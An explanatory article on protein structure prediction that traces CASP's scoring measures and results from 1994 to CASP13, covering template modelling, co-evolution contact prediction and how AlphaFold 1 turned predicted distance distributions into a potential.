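# Structural biologists' expectations before AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

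## Protein structure prediction and how CASP scores it

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind test held every two years. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Many people in the field had expected to wait years longer for such a score, and some had wondered whether anyone would ever reach it. How wrong they were depends on what the score measures and which problem they had in mind, since researchers have used "protein folding" for several different problems.

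### Sequence, structure and folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Each link in the chain is called a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, and the positions of the atoms in that shape are the protein's structure. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, John Helliwell recalls how the British crystallographer David Phillips demonstrated the difference between sequence and structure at the Royal Institution in London in 1965. Phillips hung a 32-foot string of the 129 amino acids of the enzyme lysozyme from the ceiling and put the same string, folded into a globe a few feet across, on the counter. He explained that the folding gives the enzyme its catalytic activity. What any protein does in the body depends largely on its shape, which is why biologists and drug designers want to know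 protein structures.

Experimentalists determine structures in three main ways. Crystallographers grow crystals of the protein, record how they scatter X-rays, and fit atoms to the resulting map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopists use signals from atomic nuclei to work out which parts of the molecule lie close together. Cryo-electron microscopists freeze the protein and combine many electron images of it. Any of these methods can take years, and some attempts fail. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that their laboratory in Tübingen held X-ray data on one membrane receptor for almost a decade without managing to turn the data into a structure. Sequences are much cheaper to obtain because they can be worked out from genes. DeepMind counted 180 million protein sequences in public databases against around 170,000 structures,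 or roughly one structure for every thousand sequences, in *AlphaFold* (2020), its announcement of the CASP14 result.

The hope of closing that gap by computation goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. There are exceptions (many large proteins need other proteins, called chaperones, to fold properly), but the principle gave researchers a clear task, which was to compute a protein's structure from its sequence.

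Explaining how the chain reaches that shape is a different task from predicting the shape. At the end of the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could in theory take up 10^300 shapes, so that trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Because some proteins fold within milliseconds, he inferred that a chain must follow a particular pathway, and laboratories searched for such pathways for decades. The CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues call this inference fallacious in their overview of CASP14, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). They argue that the chain's free energy falls progressively as it folds, which provides enough guidance, and that local constraints rule out most of the shapes in any case.

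A program can predict a protein's final shape correctly without modelling how the protein folds. Two of the hardest CASP14 targets (the proteins whose structures entrants had to predict) bind zinc, and another binds two haem groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's models had the surrounding parts of these proteins right, although its calculation included neither zinc nor haem. A simulation of the physical forces that left out the zinc would lack part of what holds such a site together. The network therefore did not learn a force field in the ordinary sense from known structures.

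In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi lists five problems called protein folding: predicting the structure of a single domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit), of a whole chain, and of a complex of several chains, predicting a protein's major shapes, and predicting the folding process itself. He credits AlphaFold 2 with solving a version of the whole-chain problem and regards the folding process as an open scientific question that might take five years or a hundred to answer. Lupas and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Someone who said before 2020 that protein folding would take decades more to solve may therefore have been badly wrong or may still be right, depending on which problem they meant. CASP tests only structure prediction. Entrants submit atomic coordinates with error estimates, and assessors do not score them on how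 the protein folds.

### A round of CASP, step by step

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in deducing protein structure from sequence, but this progress did not hold up when the methods were applied to real problems. Some of the successes might have been "postdictions", made by people who already knew the structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues therefore set up CASP, a test in which no entrant had access to the answers.

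A CASP round starts with a request to experimentalists. For CASP14, the organisers asked crystallographers, NMR spectroscopists and cryo-electron microscopists for details of structures they expected to make public before 15 September 2020. Some had already solved their structures and were holding them back, while others were still working on theirs. According to the round's official page, *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, the organisers released the first sequences on 18 May, about a month late because of the pandemic, and set 31 July as the last release date for regular targets.

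Automatic servers must then return models within 72 hours, while other groups normally have three weeks. The organisers publish the server models soon after the server deadline for each target, and human teams use them. On one CASP14 target, Lupas and colleagues found that eleven groups had submitted the model from a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent as their own best answer, some with minor changes. Each group can submit up to five models per target and must give an error estimate for every atom.

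In CASP14, 97 research groups from 19 countries submitted over 67,000 predictions. Experimentalists delivered 52 structures in time for the assessment, 42 from X-ray crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and three from NMR. The organisers split large proteins where it made sense to score the parts separately, which gave 96 units for the main assessment. CASP papers often call these units targets too, so target counts for the same round differ between papers.

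Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. They know the predictors only by group number and may not enter the parts of the experiment they judge. Assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that readers can distinguish real progress from a change in scoring. The organisers put the predictions and numerical results online shortly before a closing conference, which for CASP14 ran from 30 November to 4 December 2020. The assessors publish their papers in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*.

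### Kinds of target and kinds of task

The difficulty of a target depends above all on whether a related protein already has a known structure. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor keep largely the same fold even when their sequences have drifted far apart, so a predictor can use a relative's structure as a starting point, or template. CASP calls this template-based modelling. If a sequence search finds no usable template, the target belongs to free modelling, though some targets fall between the two categories. A similar fold may still be in the databank, unrecognised, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) point out in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of CASP13 (2018).

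For CASP14 the organisers renamed the two assessments. "High accuracy" replaced template-based modelling and covered targets for which most submitted models were good enough to examine in detail, while "topology" replaced free modelling and covered those for which the models were relatively poor. The organisers thus sorted targets by how well entrants predicted them, but kept the older classes as a measure of difficulty. Most CASP targets are harder to predict than the average structure recently added to the databank, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the method.

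Two other CASP tasks, refinement and contact prediction, matter for the later history. In refinement, the organisers give entrants one of the best initial models for a target and ask for a more accurate version. In contact prediction, entrants predict which pairs of residues lie close together in the folded protein, instead of the full structure. By CASP's convention, that means less than 8 ångströms apart (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom). The evidence comes from a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related sequences lined up position by position. If two positions tend to mutate together across the family, the most likely reason is that the residues touch. Enough correct contacts determine the overall shape, much as a list of distances between towns is enough to draw a map.

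CASP usually scores contact prediction by considering only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart along the chain and calculating what fraction of the L/5 most confident predictions are correct, where L is the protein's length. For a protein of 100 residues, that means 20 pairs. If 14 are real contacts, the precision is 70%.

### GDT_TS, GDT_HA and RMSD

CASP's main score for a structure is GDT_TS, the "global distance test, total score", which assessors have used since CASP3 (1998). It looks at a single atom in each residue, the alpha carbon, which marks the course of the chain's backbone. The scoring program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts the percentage of residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If P1 stands for the percentage within 1 ångström, and so on, CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula as

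GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

The stricter version, GDT_HA (for "high accuracy"), halves each cut-off:

GDT_HA = (P0.5 + P1 + P2 + P4) / 4

If a model of a 100-residue protein places 10 residues within 0.5 ångströms of their experimental positions, 30 within 1, 55 within 2, 75 within 4 and 90 within 8, its GDT_TS is (30 + 55 + 75 + 90) / 4, or 62.5, and its GDT_HA is (10 + 30 + 55 + 75) / 4, or 42.5. For this protein, GDT_TS is equivalent to giving each residue one point if it lies within 1 ångström, three quarters of a point within 2, half within 4, a quarter within 8, and nothing beyond that. The ten residues more than 8 ångströms out lower the GDT_TS by ten points, and would lower it by the same amount if they were 50 ångströms out.

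GDT_TS and GDT_HA differ by (P8 − P0.5) / 4, so a model that is roughly right almost everywhere but precisely right almost nowhere loses most on GDT_HA, the stricter score. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016) found that the gap is usually 10 to 20 points in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*. CASP introduced GDT_HA at CASP7 (2006) to register small improvements in models that were already good. For free modelling targets, where models were generally poorer, the assessors in that round used GDT_TS to draw up a shortlist and then ranked the models by eye, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*.

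The result of laying one structure over another depends on which parts are matched. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes a typical procedure. The program fits the model to the true structure on a short stretch of chain, collects every residue that now lies within the cut-off, fits again on that set, and repeats until the set stops changing. It does this from many starting stretches and keeps the largest set. A badly placed segment therefore drops out of the fit instead of pulling the rest out of position.

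The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), has no such protection. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom and its true position, so large errors weigh heavily. Suppose a model of 100 residues has 90 that are exactly 1 ångström out and a loop of ten that are 20 ångströms out. The mean of the squares is (90 × 1 + 10 × 400) / 100, or 40.9, and the RMSD is 6.4 ångströms. A model with every residue 6.4 ångströms out has the same RMSD, though it is useless for any detailed purpose. The first model has a GDT_TS of 90 and the second 25. RMSD is informative when models are good throughout, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that nearly all the best CASP14 models were. On their figures, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms over the alpha carbons, and 80 to about 2.5.

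GDT_TS uses only the positions of the alpha carbons, so it measures the backbone but not the side chains, which distinguish one amino acid from another and do much of a protein's chemical work. CASP scores side chains separately. The crystallographer Helliwell insists on distinguishing a fold, which is the course of the chain, from a structure, which is where the atoms are, and says that function depends on the structure.

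### How good is good enough?

Several authors have published rules of thumb for interpreting GDT_TS, and they agree on low scores but disagree on high ones.

| Source | Random model | Correct overall shape | Correct in detail | Comparable with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryshtafovych and colleagues on CASP13 | 20–30 | above about 50 | above about 75 | no figure |
| Kryshtafovych and colleagues on CASP14 | no figure | above 50 | no figure | above about 90 |
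| Lupas and colleagues | around 20 | around 50 | around 70, increasingly above 80 | above 95 |
| AlQuraishi | around 20 | around 50 | around 70, with side chains above 90 | above 95 |
| DeepMind, citing Moult | no figure | no figure | no figure | around 90 |

The last column matters most here, since "experimental accuracy" is what people usually meant by a solution. In principle, a prediction has experimental accuracy when it differs from an experimental structure about as much as two experimental structures of the same protein differ from each other. The organisers did not derive their figure of 90 from such a comparison. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reason that experimental error puts a score of 100 practically out of reach. In earlier rounds, the trend line for the best models stood at about 90 even for the easiest targets, so they conclude that 90 must be roughly the limit. But that ceiling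 may as easily reflect the predictors' shortcomings as experimental error. CASP14 weakened the argument, because its trend line started at about 95.

Four years earlier, Li and colleagues took about 1,700 proteins that crystallographers had solved in several crystal forms and scored each protein's structures against one another. The lowest score for any protein was above 95, and most were around 99. This suggests that a model scoring 90 is still noticeably further from a good crystal structure than a second crystal structure would be. The target's flexibility cannot explain the gap, since Li and colleagues estimated that it makes a score uncertain by no more than about 0.3 points for X-ray structures and 1.2 for NMR.

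Their test makes experimental structures look somewhat more accurate than they usually are. They used the highest-resolution structure available for each crystal form, whereas CASP targets vary in quality, and their comparison left out segments that had moved a long way between forms. In CASP14 the best models agreed less well with lower-resolution X-ray structures, and even less well with cryo-electron microscopy structures, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from the experiments. The refinement assessor, Daniel Rigden, examined 105 residues in seven targets where good models and crystal structures differed, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Crystal packing had probably bent the protein there, and the model may have been closer to its shape in the cell. Helliwell accepts that experiments have such artefacts but doubts that any single threshold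 settles the matter. He wants precision judged case by case and atom by atom.

AlphaFold 2's median score of 92.4 is above the organisers' threshold of 90 but below the 95 that Lupas and colleagues give, although a page later they too describe that median as within the range of experimental structures. So the assessors did not hold to a fixed threshold. This matters little for judging the forecasts, because the two thresholds are about five points apart, and the best models for the hardest targets had scored little more than 60 two years before.

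## What the scores showed from 1994 to 2016

### Templates and fragments, CASP1 to CASP6

CASP1 (1994) drew 35 groups, and most of their models were poor. Lupas and colleagues describe the predictions as essentially random for targets without a template, meaning a related protein of known structure. Templates were the only reliable guide, and even with one it was hard to build a model closer to the target than the template itself. Predictors overlooked distant relatives or matched the wrong residues between target and template, and they tended to make models worse when they tried to repair them by minimising their energy.

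The organisers later applied GDT_TS to these early rounds too, so the best models can be followed from the beginning. *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues, 2005) reports that the best scores for targets of middling difficulty, mostly proteins with a distant relative of known structure, rose from about 30 at CASP1 to about 60 at CASP6 (2004). In ten years, the best models of such proteins went from little better than random to roughly the right shape. Predictors had much less room to improve on the easiest targets, where the best models consistently scored above 90.

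Better database searches brought much of the gain. At first, predictors looked for templates with programs such as BLAST, which compares one sequence with another and works poorly when fewer than about 30% of the residues match. PSI-BLAST, which appeared in 1997, starts with the same search, aligns the relatives it finds, and searches again with a profile of the amino acids that occur at each position instead of the original sequence. Positions that never change across the family count for more than those that vary freely, so each pass can find more distant relatives. By CASP5 (2002), predictors were also combining the results of several search programs. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) explains that there are many more ways to align two proteins wrongly than correctly, so an alignment that several programs agree on is probably right.

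Copying a template limits how accurate a model can be, however. Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (2003) point out in *Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments* that aligning residues one place out of step puts each about 3.8 ångströms from its true position, and aligning them four places out puts each about 10 ångströms away. Under GDT_TS, a residue loses half its credit for the smaller error and all of it for the larger. Better alignment can correct such errors, but it cannot supply the parts of a protein that the template lacks. At CASP6 the best alignments for targets of middling difficulty typically came within 20% of the maximum the closest template allowed, but up to 40% of the structure had no counterpart in that template. Predictors had to take those parts from another template or build them without one. Venclovas and colleagues found no sign at CASP5 that anyone could do either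 well enough to beat a straight copy of the best template.

For proteins without any template, the main advance was fragment assembly, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington brought to CASP3 in a program called Rosetta. For each short stretch of the target, Rosetta finds pieces of known structures, three or nine residues long, with similar sequences. It then builds a shape by repeatedly replacing the backbone angles of one stretch with those of a candidate piece. It keeps most changes that improve an energy score and, at first, some that worsen it, so that the search doesn't get stuck early in a poor shape. After many such runs, it groups similar results and usually takes its answer from the middle of the largest group.

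Fragment assembly produced some impressive models of small proteins and mostly failed on large ones. The organisers tracked its progress by counting how many residues of a model lay within a given distance of their true positions. Venclovas and colleagues averaged the counts for the six best models of each target and found that only one target at CASP3 had more than 60 residues within 8 ångströms. At CASP4 (2000), 6 of 14 targets reached 60, and at CASP5 all but three of the targets that were long enough did so. The single best models showed no clear gain between CASP4 and CASP5, however, which suggests that other groups were catching up with the leaders. Results hardly changed at CASP6, where the best model had more than 40 residues within 4 ångströms for 17 of 25 targets (68%), compared with 15 of 23 (65%) at CASP5. Several CASP6 models looked much better to the eye than these counts implied,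 and in their 2005 review Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspected that the field still lacked an adequate measure for such rough models.

### How flat was the flat decade?

Looking back in 2021 at curves fitted through the best score for each target, Lupas and colleagues write that after CASP5 overall progress "largely came to a standstill" until CASP12 (2016). The organisers' 2007 overview of CASP7, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, is better evidence because it was written during that period, but it only partly supports the claim of a standstill.

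By then 253 groups were taking part, about seven times as many as at CASP1, but GDT_TS and alignment accuracy had changed only modestly since CASP6. The organisers wrote that the free modelling methods, which had caused great excitement from CASP4 on, seemed to have "run out of steam for the moment", though they added that each round had so few free modelling targets that small gains were hard to spot. They saw little sign of progress in contact prediction, but kept it in the programme because some predictors were convinced it would make a major contribution in the long run.

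The same overview reports gains in template-based modelling. Most of the best CASP7 models were more accurate than any model a predictor could have built from the single closest known structure. The organisers counted seven models that beat the best template by more than 10%, compared with four at CASP6 and none at CASP5. Pearce and Zhang quote assessors of an earlier round who were disappointed that no model came significantly closer to the target than its template. The two reviewers credit much of the change to I-TASSER, a program from Zhang's own laboratory, which combines pieces of several templates and then searches the databank again with the result. Automatic servers were also catching up with human teams, which mattered to biologists because many of the servers were open to anyone.

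The organisers were not neutral about progress, and they admit that they would like to think CASP caused some of it. But they published the flat measures beside the encouraging ones, and the gains they describe were often small in absolute terms, so their account is consistent with a nearly level trend line.

The organisers' assessments of the gains in the following years depended on when they were writing. Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2013), in *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*, compared CASP10 (2012) with CASP5 and found a substantial improvement in template-based models, mainly in regions that predictors could not easily take from a single template. Six years later, in their overview of CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the improvement in such regions between CASP5 and CASP12 modest. By then they could compare it with the much larger gain at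 CASP13. They also acknowledged that most recent rounds before CASP13 had shown very limited overall improvement in GDT_TS.

Some progress did not appear in the main score. When the organisers made refinement a separate category at CASP8 (2008), entrants could improve some of the starting models only marginally. By CASP11 (2014) and CASP12 the best groups were improving 60 to 70% of them. Refinement improved more than those figures show, because predictors built successful refinement methods into their ordinary modelling, which made the starting models harder to improve. Predictors also got better at judging models. In 2005 many reported that they often generated an accurate model of a small protein but could not pick it out from the inaccurate ones. By CASP12 the best selection programs chose models that scored on average only 5 GDT_TS points below the best available.

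It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better methods. The databases of sequences and structures grew throughout the period, which gave predictors more relatives to align and more templates to copy. Venclovas and colleagues raised the question in 2003 and concluded that the answer was "a bit of both", since using the extra data took much new algorithm development. A later essay, *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, says that results had largely plateaued by CASP11 after correcting for the larger databases.

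"Stagnation" fairly describes free modelling and contact prediction from CASP5 until CASP11, but it is too strong for template-based modelling, where progress slowed but did not stop. The organisers said in 2005 that the task would be complete when almost all models scored above 90, regardless of the target's difficulty. The hard targets mattered most by that standard, and their scores had hardly improved.

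### Finding contacts in related sequences

The idea that ended the flat period was more than twenty years old. In the early 1990s researchers suggested that a family of related proteins should contain traces of which residues touch. If a mutation swaps a small residue in the protein's core for a bulky one and the core no longer packs properly, a second mutation that makes a neighbouring residue smaller can repair the damage. Over millions of years these paired changes leave a pattern in the family's sequences, which researchers call co-evolution.

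To look for it, a predictor gathers as many relatives of the target as possible into a multiple sequence alignment and compares its columns in pairs. A common early measure was mutual information:

MI(i, j) = Σ f_ij(a, b) × ln [ f_ij(a, b) / ( f_i(a) × f_j(b) ) ]

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at position i, f_ij(a, b) is the share with a at position i and b at position j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. The result is zero if the two positions vary independently and is higher the more strongly they vary together.

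But positions can vary together without touching. If residue A touches B, and B touches C, a change at A may cause a change at B, which then causes one at C. A and C will appear linked even though they may be far apart.

Suppose, as an invented example, that positions A, B and C each carry a positive or a negative charge, equally often, and that touching residues tend to have opposite charges. A and B have opposite charges in 90% of the sequences, and so, independently, do B and C. A and C, which do not touch, then have the same charge in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the sequences, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose another pair, D and E, do touch but have opposite charges in only 75% of the sequences. A method that examines one pair at a time then ranks the false contact A–C above the true contact D–E.

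The remedy is to explain all the pairs at once. Expressed as correlations, the links in the example are −0.8 for A–B, −0.8 for B–C and +0.64 for A–C. Multiplying the first two gives exactly 0.64, so the link between A and C disappears once B is taken into account. Direct coupling analysis, which predictors took up from around 2010, does this for the whole protein. It usually fits a single probability model to the alignment:

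P(a_1, …, a_L) = (1/Z) × exp [ Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ e_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

P is the probability of a complete sequence of L residues. The terms h_i describe which amino acids are favored at each position independently of the others, e_ij describe the direct coupling between two positions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, a good fit would give A–B and B–C strong couplings and A–C a coupling near zero. The predictor then ranks all pairs by coupling strength and takes the top pairs as probable contacts.

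This calculation needs a lot of data. With twenty amino acids and a symbol for gaps, each pair of positions has 21 × 21, or 441, possible combinations. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs, so the model has more than two million coupling values to fit. Programs such as PSICOV penalise couplings so that only those well supported by the alignment stand out. Even so, the CASP13 overview gives several hundred suitable sequences as the minimum for accurate predictions.

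Finally, the predictor uses the contacts to build a structure. A fragment assembly program can give a better energy score to any shape that brings a predicted pair within 8 ångströms, which steers the search away from most wrong shapes. Alternatively, the predictor can search the databank for a known structure that fits the contacts, and find a template that a sequence search would have missed.

For many years the precision of contact predictions at CASP, by the usual L/5 measure, stayed at 20% or a little higher. The best group reached 27% at CASP11 and 47% at CASP12. For a protein of 100 residues, that is a rise from about four correct contacts out of 20 to nine or ten. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in their overview of CASP12, call this the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance leading to better models. Other groups improved too. Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved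 protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, report a mean precision of 43.27% for their automatic server on 35 free modelling domains, though they caution that the CASP12 assessment may have overestimated it.

Better contact predictions soon led to better structures. At CASP11 the new methods gave accurate models for only two larger proteins without a template, and by CASP12 most groups had adopted these methods. Before CASP12, predictors had almost never got the overall shape right for a free modelling target longer than 100 residues. For half of the 32 such targets at CASP12, the best model scored above 50. The target with the most known relatives had 5,095 sequences in its alignment, and all the contacts predicted for it with most confidence were correct. Its best model scored 80, while twenty server models averaged 39.

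Template-based models improved at CASP12 as well, but the organisers found no sign that predicted contacts had contributed directly. They credited better alignments and better modelling of regions that the main template did not cover. Pearce and Zhang estimate that from CASP11 to CASP13, the top groups' models still reached experimental quality for only about 20% of the proteins that had good templates and for none of the rest.

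### What people expected before CASP13

The best-known early verdict is "Proteins 1, Computer 0", the headline of George Johnson's report on CASP2 (1996) in the New York Times of 25 March 1997. Lupas and colleagues quote from the report an organiser who found the results encouraging but still very far from useful, and an assessor who joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". In *Progress in protein structure prediction* (2001), a review of CASP4, Murzin granted that the state of the art had changed but still asked whether there had been progress.

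The organisers' own papers give fuller outlooks, and they usually name the obstacle.

| Published | Source | Expectation | Time given | Obstacles named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Venclovas and colleagues | a very long way to go before models compete with experiment | none | alignment errors; no way to improve on a copied template |
| 2005 | Kryshtafovych and colleagues | excellent models of proteins with known relatives, if the pace held | another decade | refinement; alignment; no reliable way to pick the best model |
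| 2007 | *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* | further advance only with more physics | none | too little physics in the methods; picking the best model |
| 2018 | Moult and colleagues on CASP12 | contact methods more and more useful as sequence databases grow | none | too few related sequences for some targets; wrong division into domains; unreliable refinement |

Only the 2005 review gave a number of years in its outlook. The best scores for middling targets had risen by about 30 points in ten years, and another 30 points would have taken them to about 90 by 2014, the score at which the organisers would call the task complete. But the forecast depended on the pace continuing, and the review gave reasons to doubt that it would, since the parts of a protein missing from any single template would require "a different sort of progress". The pace did not continue,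 and in 2014 models at that level were still the exception. The organisers made no such forecast for proteins without a template, where the trend of the previous two rounds was almost level and, if extended, would never have reached 90.

Phrases such as "a very long way to go" are harder to check. Venclovas and colleagues wrote theirs seventeen years before CASP14, which could reasonably be called a long way. Lupas and colleagues say the standstill led some in the field to wonder whether a solution would ever come, but they wrote this after the CASP14 result and name nobody, so it is much weaker evidence than the outlooks in the table.

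In 2007 the organisers thought it clear that "more physics must be brought back into modeling", and they invited physicists who worked on folding to the CASP7 meeting. Ten years later they recalled that the refinement category had grown out of the belief that methods based on databases were nearing their limits and that only a return to physics could produce models to rival experiment. The physical approach was sound in principle, but it required a great deal of computation. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated the folding of a fragment of just 36 residues. The simulation took two months on a massively parallel supercomputer, and the resulting model was 4.5 ångströms from the true structure.

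By 2016 the belief had proved partly right for refinement, where three of the four best methods at CASP12 used simulations of physical forces. But the jump on the hard targets came from statistics on sequences, where the CASP7 overview had reported little sign of progress. Some groups at CASP12 were already trying deep neural networks on the same problem. According to the CASP13 overview, the networks' effect showed clearly in the scores only at CASP13, when contact precision rose to 70%.

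## AlphaFold 1 at CASP13 and how the field judged it

By CASP13, most of the leading methods relied on deep neural networks. DeepMind, a newcomer to the field, used them in its first CASP entry, AlphaFold (now called AlphaFold 1), which took first place on the hardest targets. DeepMind was then known mainly for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-champion Go player in 2016. CASP13 was the last round before AlphaFold 2, so researchers' expectations for 2020 depended heavily on how they judged the result.

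### From alignment to structure

AlphaFold 1 began as most rival methods did, with a multiple sequence alignment and a direct coupling model fitted to it. Contact prediction programs of that type reduce each pair of positions to one number, the strength of the coupling. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, explain that they gave their neural network both this number and the 484 values it summarizes, so the network could learn which patterns of coupling matter.

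The network was of a type developed for recognising images. In effect, it treated a protein as a square picture with a row and a column for every residue, so that each pixel stood for a pair of residues. A contact predictor only classifies each pair as in contact or not, so it gives the same label to pairs 10 and 20 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 1 instead gave each pair a probability for each of 64 distance ranges, each about 0.3 ångströms wide, between 2 and 22 ångströms. DeepMind called the full set of these distributions a distogram, short for distance histogram. A distribution spread over many ranges indicated uncertainty, and narrower distributions tended to be more accurate.

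DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 protein domains of known structure. The network processed patches of 64 by 64 residues rather than whole proteins. By shifting the patches at random, the team got thousands of training examples from a single protein. The team also trained the network on random halves of each alignment so that it would cope better with proteins that have few known relatives. The network had about 21 million adjustable parameters, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, and the final prediction averaged the output of four such networks.

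The next step turned the distogram into an energy function, or potential: a formula that assigns a number to every shape the chain could take, with lower numbers for more plausible shapes. Its main part was

V = − Σ ln [ P(d_ij) / P_ref(d_ij) ]

Here d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate shape, and P is the probability the network gave that distance. P_ref is the probability a smaller network gave it without the sequence or the alignment as input, and the sum runs over all pairs. Dividing by P_ref corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that length. Suppose the main network gives a 30% probability to a range of distances and the smaller one gives it 5%. A shape that puts the pair in that range is favored, with a term of −ln 6, or about −1.8. If the probabilities are 2% and 10%, the shape is penalized, with a term of −ln 0.2, or about +1.6. DeepMind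 added two further terms, one for the likely angles of the backbone and one, taken from Rosetta, that stops atoms from overlapping.

The last step was to find the shape with the lowest potential. The program described the chain by two rotation angles per residue, or 310 angles for a protein of 155 residues. The potential was a smooth function of these angles, so the program could calculate how a small change in each would affect it. It then adjusted all the angles slightly to lower the potential, and repeated this until the shape settled, after a few hundred steps. This method, gradient descent, is also used to train neural networks. The resulting shape might not have the lowest potential, so the program ran the descent 5,000 times for each chain, mostly starting from its best earlier shapes with the angles disturbed by 30 degrees. A final pass with Rosetta added the side chains.

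DeepMind had planned to use fragment assembly instead, one domain at a time, with fragments that another neural network generated. In the slides they showed at the CASP13 meeting, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues wrote under "What went wrong" that they had discovered only midway through the round that gradient descent worked. They also listed there that their models of a target tended to resemble one another even when all were wrong.

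Senior and colleagues later removed the terms of the potential one at a time to see which mattered. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches its experimental one. The full method averaged about 0.64 on their test proteins, but only 0.266 without the distance term. Removing any other term lowered the average only slightly.

### Two academic rivals

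Jinbo Xu, whose group had developed one of the first serious deep networks for contact prediction, also moved from contacts to distances before CASP13. He and DeepMind appear to have arrived at the idea independently. Xu described his program, RaptorX, in a preprint a few weeks before the organisers released the results. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed at CASP13, recalled in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), that some people in the field had expected Xu's approach to win. AlQuraishi already knew the result when he wrote this, but had learned it only weeks earlier. His account suggests that insiders had seen that distance prediction was strong but had not expected DeepMind to be the one to benefit from it.

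The third method came from Yang Zhang's group, whose I-TASSER program had been among the best for years. The method still relied on contacts. AlQuraishi compared the three approaches in his post and again in a peer-reviewed letter.

| | Zhang group | Xu's RaptorX | AlphaFold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | alignment | alignment | alignment |
| Prediction for each pair | contact or no contact | probability of each distance range | probability of each distance range |
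| What the folding step used | the contacts | a lower and an upper limit on the distance | the whole distribution |
| Folding step | I-TASSER | CNS, a program that fits a chain to distance limits | gradient descent |
| Energy function | the same for every protein | none | specific to the protein |
| Known structures as templates | yes | no | no |

RaptorX and AlphaFold 1 both predicted probability distributions for the distances between pairs of residues, but Xu's RaptorX used less of that information. AlQuraishi wrote in his post that Xu kept only the most likely distance. He corrected this in his letter, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), writing that RaptorX calculated distance limits from the mean and variance of each distribution. This still lost some information. Suppose a network gives a pair a 60% probability of being 8 ångströms apart and a 40% probability of being 16 apart.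 The mean is 11.2 ångströms, a distance the network considers very unlikely, and limits set around it favour the middle over either 8 or 16. AlphaFold 1's potential would have a dip at 8 and a shallower one at 16, and the rest of the protein would determine which distance was right.

The Zhang group had poorer information but a stronger folding engine. I-TASSER could use templates and a long-tested energy function, and the group came second to DeepMind in free modelling and first in template-based modelling. AlQuraishi thought that the gains from Xu's distances and Zhang's folding engine had not been combined because the two groups worked separately and competed with each other.

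### The scores

The assessors ranked CASP13's 98 entrants by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's model is above or below the average for that target. Over the 43 domains in free modelling and the borderline category next to it, AlphaFold 1's z-scores summed to 68.3 and the next group's to 48.2. AlphaFold 1 built a model with a TM-score of at least 0.7 for 24 of these domains, while the next best method did so for 14. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own CASP13 paper, reports an average GDT_TS of 61.4, with 70 or more on 11 of the 43 domains. AlphaFold 1's models thus typically approximated the overall fold well but got many details wrong.

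AlphaFold 1 didn't come first on every target. The assessors also chose the best models for each target by eye, and AlphaFold 1 had nearly twice as many of these as the next group. But *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, the slides that the free modelling assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro made for the December 2018 meeting, lists six groups outside the top five that each had the only best model for some target. On one of these targets, T0998, ZHOU-SPOT did much better than any other group. AlQuraishi names T0998 as a target on which methods that depend on co-evolution did badly for lack of related sequences. DeepMind didn't use templates, and on targets that had them, AlphaFold 1 came fourth if the assessors counted each group's first model and first if they counted the best of five.

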